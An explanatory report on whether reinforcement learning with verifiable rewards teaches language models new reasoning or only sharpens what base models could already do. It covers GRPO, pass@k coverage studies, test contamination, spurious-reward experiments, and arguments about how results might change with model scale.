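# Whether reinforcement learning studies on small models show what larger models trained on broader data can learn to reason about

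## The question and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train one in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text and becomes a base model. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers to problems, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers add steps in between, such as training on worked solutions.

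Reinforcement learning raises test scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new ways of reasoning or mostly makes the model more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. Much of the evidence for the second view comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that were trained on public mathematics and coding problems. The strongest systems are far larger and learn from much more varied material, so results from small models may not hold for them.

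### One step of training

This report concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program that compares the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs the code written for a coding problem against tests.

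*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run that produced the model R1-Zero. The run started from a base model with no prior training on worked reasoning examples, an approach researchers call zero RL. At each step the model wrote 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The checker gave credit for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning inside the required tags, but it did not grade the reasoning itself. Each step ended with a small change to the weights, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

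The rule for changing the weights was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It turns the rewards for one question into "advantages":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of rollouts for that question. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct rollouts more probable and those of wrong rollouts less probable, in proportion to their advantages. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, a clipping rule limits what one update can gain by changing a probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from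 a reference copy of itself. An older method, PPO, took its baseline from a separate network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

A lone success among 16 rollouts is strongly reinforced, with an advantage of +3.87. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question at that step. Most of the dispute comes from this fact. The model learns only from answers it produces, and early in training it produces what pretraining has made likely. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains a success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, a group almost never contains a success. RL might still lead to a solution indirectly, because training on other problems can change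 the model enough that it solves this one later. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. This gain is consistent with both views, because accuracy is averaged over attempts and rises whether the model learns to solve new problems or more often solves those it could already sometimes solve.

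### Counting what a model can solve at all

To tell those cases apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The metric comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

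Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible k-sized subsets of the n answers that contain no correct one. Averaging over problems gives the score. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate p = c/n and compute 1 − (1−p)^k, but this comes out too low on average. With 2 correct answers in 200 and k = 100, the proper formula gives 0.75 and the shortcut 0.63.

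Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| k | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Training raises accuracy eightfold, but the base model is ahead from k = 18 onward. At 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly everything, while the trained model solves only half. Training could cause this because most groups of 16 attempts at the first problem include a success and few groups at the second do, so the updates mostly favour whatever works on the first.

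Real models can resemble the toy case. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the base and finished versions of Google's Gemma-4 31B 128 times on each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The base model solved 0% of tasks every time, 87.6% sometimes and 12.4% never. The finished version solved 26.0% every time, 30.0% sometimes and 44.0% never. These differences may not all be due to RL, because Google has not fully disclosed what it did between the two released models, and the base model had the help of a simple prompt and a lenient parser for its tool calls.

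A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve within a stated, large number of samples, k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made coverage central to the debate when they found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k. They used values of k up to 1,024 and acknowledged weaknesses in the measure. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts, so they read some of the successful solutions. With an astronomically large k, even random tokens would solve every problem, so k has to be small enough to be practical.

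Results also depend on two things that are easier to overlook, chance and temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so comparing two models at a single temperature can favour one of them. As for chance, the base model in the toy example solves the second problem once in a hundred attempts on average, but in about 8% of runs it fails all 256 attempts, and an experimenter would then record the problem as unsolvable for that model.

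### Sharpening, discovery and emergence

Sharpening means raising the probability of correct answers that the model already gave sometimes. Discovery means enabling the model to solve a problem that the starting model did not solve within the same large number of samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a simple test of the difference. It selected 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after, when the model always chose the most likely next token. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each, so all of these apparent gains were sharpening, as one would expect with problems this easy.

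Some papers use "sharpening" in a stricter sense. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the question as whether the trained model's distribution over answers is just a "sharper" version of the base model's. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small chess-playing language models, Shen, Li and colleagues write this as a formula in which the new probability of each move is proportional to the old probability raised to a power α greater than 1. With α = 2, three moves at 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. If the third move is the correct one, the model becomes less likely to choose it, so strict sharpening can make a model worse at a problem, which is one way to lose coverage.

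Whether a change counts as "discovery" also depends on the test. Shen and colleagues use "tail discovery" for cases where training lifts a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But a move at 4% would appear at least once in 64 samples 93% of the time, so the coverage test would count raising it into the top three as sharpening.

The size of the task also makes a difference. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million, which in practice means never. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about a third of the time. Training could then be described as making the steps more reliable or as making the whole problem solvable. I don't think either description is wrong, but a study should report whether it measures success on steps or on whole problems.

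An ability is emergent if it appears at larger scale but is absent, or too rare to measure, at smaller scale. *DeepSeek-R1* applies the word both to abilities that come with model size and to habits, such as self-checking, that became common as R1-Zero's RL training went on. The second use causes confusion because it doesn't concern scale. Researchers also disagree about how much of emergence is a product of the metric.

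### Two questions that get confused

To test whether RL expands a given model's coverage, an experimenter measures pass@k at large k before and after training. Testing whether the answer changes with the model's size or the breadth of its training data requires the same comparison at several sizes or on several kinds of data. A careful result on a 7-billion-parameter model can settle whether RL expanded that model's coverage without showing whether it would do the same for a larger model or one trained on broader data.

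To measure what RL adds, we compare models of each size before and after training. Comparing a very large model with a small one after RL can overstate RL's effect, because the large base model already solves more problems than the small base model. Even the before-and-after comparison can mislead if a strong base model solves almost the whole test within 256 samples, because the test then has few problems left that only the RL-trained model could solve.

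Oh and colleagues report one case where size mattered. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4 base model had not caught up with its finished version after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter base model pulled ahead of its finished version after about three. If anything, the loss of coverage got worse with size, which is the opposite of what someone hoping for discovery at scale would want. However, the finished models were general-purpose and had extended reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about large models that reason at length.

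The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both camps could be partly right. It proposes that RL sharpens abilities the base model already has and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. That limit depends on pretraining. If this is correct, RL on the same problems could sharpen existing abilities in one model, unlock new behaviour in a second and produce no learning in a third.

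### Why forecasters care

For Shen and colleagues, the answer affects how to divide compute. More should go to pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and more to RL if it can discover new ones. The answer also matters to forecasters. If RL only sharpens, then once it has made the base model's existing abilities reliable, further progress depends on better pretraining. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) lists as an open question whether RL gains would in that case "cap out soon". If RL discovers, RL compute is a second source of new abilities.

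At first, developers could increase RL compute very quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *How far can reasoning models scale?*, put the cost of DeepSeek-R1's RL stage at about a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. OpenAI's o3 apparently used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that growth at this pace would reach the limits of total training compute within perhaps a year, then slow to about fourfold a year.

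The amount of compute RL needs could matter more than whether it expands coverage. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% takes roughly 10,000 times more RL compute, or 100 times more compute at the time of use, spent on longer reasoning. If that is right, RL could discover new abilities and still require too much compute to be a practical way to get many of them. The estimate relies on OpenAI's charts, some of which lack numbers on an axis, and it concerns accuracy, so it cannot show whether coverage grew.

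Even if there is a ceiling, RL can still have substantial room to improve a model. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy on competition problems was still more than 40 percentage points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts, so even RL that only sharpened could have raised single-attempt accuracy much further.

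## Small-model studies that found no new reasoning

Most arguments that RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has go back to experiments Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. They found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions when each model was allowed many attempts per problem (large k in pass@k).

The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Other teams had already made the RL versions, mostly by zero RL on public problem sets such as GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (school competition problems). The code tests used DeepCoder-14B, which started from a distilled model, and Coder-R1, which started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. A third set of tests used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model trained for the study on geometry problems with diagrams.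 Results were much the same in all three areas.

### Accuracy rose and coverage did not

Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on the Qwen2.5-7B base model to follow the effect over time. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and held out 821 others. Each training step used 128 questions, with eight rollouts per question.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) |
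|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by about three points. Some of that drop may be ordinary overfitting, since 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. By step 150, accuracy on the held-out problems had more than doubled, and pass@256 had fallen by less than one point. After that, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. So the evidence that RLVR left coverage roughly unchanged is stronger than the evidence that it inevitably shrinks coverage.

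The flat coverage is harder to dismiss. The base model failed all 256 attempts on about 250 of the held-out problems, so RL had plenty of room to improve coverage. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, which made little difference. Held-out pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. Using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap.

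An average can stay flat when a model gains some problems and loses others, but Qwen2.5-7B gained none on AIME 2024 after RL. It solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before RL and 19 of those 23 after. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems from the LiveCodeBench test, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20. One of those 20 was a problem the starting model had missed, which could easily be luck.

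### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning and not just its final answers. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens to problem x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

where y_t is the t-th token. They picked two AIME 2024 problems and drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from its RL version. When the base model scored them all, the RL version's answers fell at the low end of the range for its own answers, meaning that they resembled things it was especially likely to write.

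The test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a large difference at one of them. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would write once in a million tries. Perplexity would be only 1.4% higher than if that token were certain. The test is good evidence that RL did not change the model's general style of reasoning, but it can't rule out that RL added a few rare and decisive steps.

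Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, repeated the pass@k comparison on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and also found no improvement at k = 256. Of 18 test problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, 11 stayed in that range after RL, 3 dropped to zero and 4 improved. RL helped most on problems the base model already solved fairly often, as would be expected because GRPO depends on successful rollouts.

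But another of their experiments seems to count against the view that RL merely reweights old answers. When they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy went from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on the RL model's correct answers instead, it reached 74.2%, about the same as the RL model itself, so the RL model's answers were evidently better training data. Kim and colleagues conclude that such answers were absent from the base model's output before training, but the experiment doesn't establish this. They used at most eight correct answers per problem from each model, so the base model might have produced answers of the better kind too rarely for them to be selected.

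### Distillation as the contrast

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with an RL-trained version and with a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers written by its much stronger R1 model. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every k they plotted. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore had room to learn to solve more problems, but RLVR on its own answers had not taught it to do so.

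Kim and colleagues studied what a distilled model learns from its teacher. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, a difference of four problems on the 30-problem test. The base model did not improve with 512 attempts. They then trained their own distilled model on a strong teacher's answers, using only questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. This model became more accurate, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, as with RL.

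They read this as evidence that distillation widens coverage only when it brings in new knowledge. That is plausible, but the two distilled models were also trained on different amounts of data. DeepSeek used 800,000 answers, while Kim and colleagues used at most four answers to each of fewer than 7,500 questions. Either way, the comparison with RL is uneven, because a distilled model learns from a stronger model's text, while a model in RLVR only gets scores for its own answers.

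### Where the alternatives disappear

In a 2026 follow-up, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li looked for the point in an answer at which variety is lost. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share of the distinct solutions a model found, as well as whether it found any. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one group starts with 4 ×.

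PPO training raised the Qwen2.5-3B base model's accuracy from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275. Over the same steps, pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%, and the share of distinct solutions found in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. No problem that the model missed at step 50 became solvable by step 275. A separate GRPO run, starting from an instruction-tuned model, narrowed the range of solutions in the same way.

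Zhou and Li used step 50 as their baseline, rather than the untrained model, because much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers were in a valid format. Its pass@256 was only 22.8%, so a before-and-after comparison would make RL appear to widen coverage.

To locate the loss, they measured how probable valid solutions written by a program were early and late in the PPO run. Tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less probable on average, while later tokens became only about a quarter less probable. They then supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish. At step 275, it completed a solution of the chosen kind 21.2% of the time with the opening and 1.8% without it. At step 50, the rate with the opening was 11.3%. The model had mostly stopped starting the alternative solutions,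 although it had become better at completing them.

They explain this with a simple expression. If the model chooses an opening with probability q and then succeeds with probability μ, the chance that G rollouts include at least one success through that opening is

1 − (1 − qμ)^G

With eight rollouts per group and two openings that each succeed half the time (μ = 0.5), an opening that the model chooses 60% of the time gets rewarded in 94% of groups, while one that it chooses 1% of the time gets rewarded in about 4%. Small early differences in how often the model chooses each opening can therefore grow during training.

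Zhou and Li also studied larger models on six standard math tests. Since no program can list every solution to these problems, they used the variety of first calculations as a stand-in for the variety of openings. The table gives averages for 7-billion-parameter models, including OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had supervised and preference training before RLVR.

| 7-billion-parameter model | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) | Variety of first calculation (entropy) |
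|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 after zero RL | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 52.6 | 79.5 | 1.24 |
| OLMo-3 before RLVR | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 |

Zero RL reduced the variety of first calculations by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion, but pass@64 barely changed at either size. So these larger models, like the smaller ones, started their solutions in less varied ways, but they did not lose the ability to solve problems as the smaller ones had, at least within 64 attempts. For example, on one grade-school problem, the base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After zero RL, the model never solved it that way in 64 attempts, but it could still solve the problem.

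OLMo-3 kept most of its variety during RLVR, and its pass@64 rose by more than four points. With only 64 samples, the gain might still come from making rare successes more frequent, but it suggests that narrowing depends on the training recipe and is not an automatic result of RL.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Base models give more varied answers than RL-trained ones, so lucky guesses may help them more at large k.

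Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in June 2025 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-pass@k, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer only if the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is also correct and complete. They compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL version trained with a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

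If that holds, it is discovery in a meaningful sense, because the trained model found valid solutions to some problems that the base model never validly solved in 1,024 attempts. But the result depends on the judge. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade each one several times and checked some of its hardest decisions themselves. A judge that requires complete reasoning may also reject terse but sound solutions, and base models may write more of those. The gap was small on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and AMC 2023, another American competition, where the base model soon found valid solutions too. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics questions.

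To check solutions themselves, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems that looked guessable, which left 18, and read every solution that reached the correct answer on the hardest of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems, excluding an ambiguous seventh, and the RL model had one for 4 of 6. In the visual tests, both models had one for 7 of 8. These checks show that base models do sometimes reason their way to correct answers on hard problems, but they are far too small to show that lucky answers don't affect where the curves cross. The AIME check also used a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues studied one with 32 billion parameters.

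The objection is weaker for coding problems and Countdown. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. In Countdown, the answer is the calculation itself, so a wrong calculation cannot earn credit.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let p be the probability that the reasoning is correct, α the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it is incorrect. With large groups of rollouts, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training pushes towards correct reasoning even though only the answers are checked. The proof assumes that each group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't cover problems where every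 rollout fails. It explains why RL improves the reasoning on problems the model can already sometimes answer, but sharpening would also do that.

### Memorised tests and random rewards

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5, which is a further weakness because the model may have memorized some of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked them to continue it. The table gives the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduced exactly.

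| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only part of each question. The obvious explanation is that its pretraining data included the older tests.

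Such contamination biases the coverage comparison towards "no new reasoning". A problem whose answer the base model can recall already counts as solvable, so solving it after RL cannot count as new reasoning. If RL makes the model less likely to recite that answer, this looks like a loss of reasoning ability. Qwen2.5-7B could complete 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, which is enough to affect the comparison because the base and trained models differ by four problems on that test.

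Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. On Minerva, which showed almost no sign of contamination, Yue and colleagues also found more problems with a success rate of zero after RL than before. They saw similar curves with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had memorised much less.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Because the answers had many decimal places, the reward gave partial credit for closeness. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on five- and ten-step calculations than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, did not. Sixteen attempts is a weaker test than the 256 or 1,024 used in the coverage studies, but the result suggests that RL can combine reliable single steps into longer chains that the starting model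 rarely got right.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They measured the gain on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward during training | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a known wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random, half of all answers | 21.4 |
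| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must come from abilities the model already had. Much of the gain may be trivial, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat template badly lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement from RL only brings the model back to what it could do without the template.

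It is still unclear how random rewards help. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion. If that limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% reaches it at 60%. A token at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so its increases are never clipped. Averaged over random rewards, this favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and it was right 60.9% of the time when it did so and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%.

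Wu and colleagues accept the clipping account but think clipping mainly brings out memorised answers. Neither explanation covers every case. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help without contamination. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open.

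*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using the effect to find out how much dormant ability a model has, by training it with random rewards. Even when the problems were strings of random tokens, adding an ordinary math instruction sharply changed the training result.

In the debate about sharpening, the random-reward results support Yue and colleagues on what happened in these particular models, since random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But they also make MATH-500 with a Qwen model a poor test of whether training can discover new reasoning, because so much of the available improvement requires no learning from the reward. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models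 gained less from spurious rewards, and they suspect this is because larger models have more knowledge from pretraining that the training can bring out.

### How far the results reach

These studies mostly use Qwen2.5 models, with an occasional Llama for comparison, and public mathematics problems. Their tests also often leave little room for a model to show new reasoning. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts. The Omni-MATH experiment is more informative because it leaves more room, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training problems.

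Training was also short. The 450 steps in that experiment amounted to about 460,000 rollouts, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million. Shao and colleagues limit their support for the sharpening view to the amounts of compute common in open-source work.

The models in the main experiments wrote one answer and received one score, which Yue and colleagues suggest may partly explain their result. Almost any answer that departs far from what pretraining made likely is nonsense and earns no reward, so the model has little chance of finding a new method. An agent that acts over many turns and sees the consequences might gather experience that pretraining never supplied. Yue and colleagues later extended the comparison to Magistral-Medium, a much stronger model, but in their original paper they explicitly leave open whether more RLVR could eventually enable a model to reason beyond its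 base model.

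## Why the answer could change with scale

RLVR can only reward answers that the model produces. One theoretical argument is that RL therefore can't take a model of any size beyond its base model. A competing argument is that the result of RL depends heavily on how good the base model is, so a modest improvement in pretraining could greatly extend what RL can teach.

### Answers the model never samples

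Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, put the limiting argument as a theorem. For a given problem, a model's support is the set of correct answers, reasoning included, to which it gives a probability above zero. If q is the base model and π is the model after RLVR, then

supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

If the base model has a probability of exactly zero of giving a correct answer, the trained model does too. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model could never solve more problems than the base model.

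The theorem assumes strictly on-policy training, in which the model learns only from its own current answers. It also rules out an answer only if the model initially gives that answer a probability of exactly zero, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. The softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token at least a tiny probability. Every language model therefore has some chance of producing any possible text, so the theorem rules nothing out.

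They therefore replace zero with a small cutoff probability, such as one in 10,000, below which training is unlikely to sample an answer. A second theorem limits how much one update can raise an answer's probability from below the cutoff, provided the model has stayed close to the base model. But this limit is loose because it includes the term √(2δ), where δ is the allowed drift from the base model (measured as KL divergence). A drift of only 0.01 makes that term 0.14, so the theorem would allow an answer's probability to go from one in a million to 14%.

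A later version of the paper analyses an idealised form of RL that only reweights the base model's answers, multiplying the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. Under this method, pass@k can't fall at any k. In the limit, the model always solves any problem that the base model had any chance of solving, even one in a billion. Real RL does much worse because it has to find correct answers by sampling, and because all problems share the same model weights, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another.

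Whether a problem counts as reachable also depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had unusually long RL training after distillation. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the distilled starting model solved 29% within 256 attempts and 90% within 4,096, while ProRL solved all of them within eight. An experimenter who stopped at 256 attempts would conclude that RL had made 71% of the puzzles newly solvable, compared with 10% at 4,096. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, an experimenter could only conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

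Across 3,404 problems from standard tests, with between 2,048 and 8,192 attempts at each, the ProRL model solved 36 problems that its base model did not, but failed to solve 163 that its base model did. This supports the limiting argument as a description of what RL tends to do in small models, but doesn't prove what RL must do in large ones.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p¹⁰. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is

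1 − (1 − p¹⁰)¹⁶

With GRPO, a group in which all 16 rollouts fail teaches the model nothing about correctness.

| Success per step | Whole problem | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 9.2% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 99.9% | about 100% |

When the model's reliability at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of only 1.4, groups of attempts with at least one success become about 24 times as common. The same RL run could therefore achieve almost nothing with the weaker model but make rapid progress with the stronger one. If larger models or better data raise per-step reliability even gradually, RL's failure on hard problems in a small model is weak evidence that it would fail in a large one.

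Even at a rate of 1.6%, about 15 groups in a training set of 1,000 such problems would contain a success on each pass through the data, and what the model learned from those might help with the rest. Developers can also sample more rollouts per problem, but this is a compute-intensive substitute for a better base model. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, every extra step halves its success rate, so using 256 rollouts instead of 16 only lets it handle problems four steps longer with the same chance of a success.

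*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar dependence for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of answers the checker must score is roughly proportional to 1/α. In the ten-step example, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 70% would cut that number by a factor of about 29.

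When the base model does no better than random guessing, the number of guesses it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For an answer of N tokens with k choices for each, the worst case is on the order of k^N guesses. If the checker marks every token as the model writes it, the number falls to the order of N × k. With ten tokens and ten choices for each, that is one hundred guesses instead of ten billion.

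This kind of partial credit can also help real models, although the evidence so far is limited. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem. The model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a right-or-wrong reward, and to 92.2% with credit for five intermediate results.

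The model had already solved the problem about five times in 128 attempts (3.9%), although the paper presents the result as RL teaching behaviour with almost no support in the base model. When the model was first trained to avoid the answer, it started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although it did learn some of the intermediate results.

In another of their experiments, the target was a film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and almost always afterward. The larger and newer Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples and learned nothing, so a bigger model does not necessarily start with a better chance of producing a particular target.

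At 70% per step, in the last column of the table, RL has enough successes to learn from, but the base model would also solve the problem almost every time it had 256 attempts. The coverage test would therefore count the improvement as sharpening rather than discovery. RL can usually learn directly from a problem only if the starting model can solve it within about as many attempts as training makes. Scale could therefore let RL improve models on much harder problems without producing discovery in the strict sense. Discovery would mostly have to come indirectly, from what a model learns on other problems.

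### Practising on easier problems

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such route. It calls the sharp drop in success on long problems the "multiplicative barrier". If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If practising single steps raises the success rate on each to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time, even if it never practised the whole problem.

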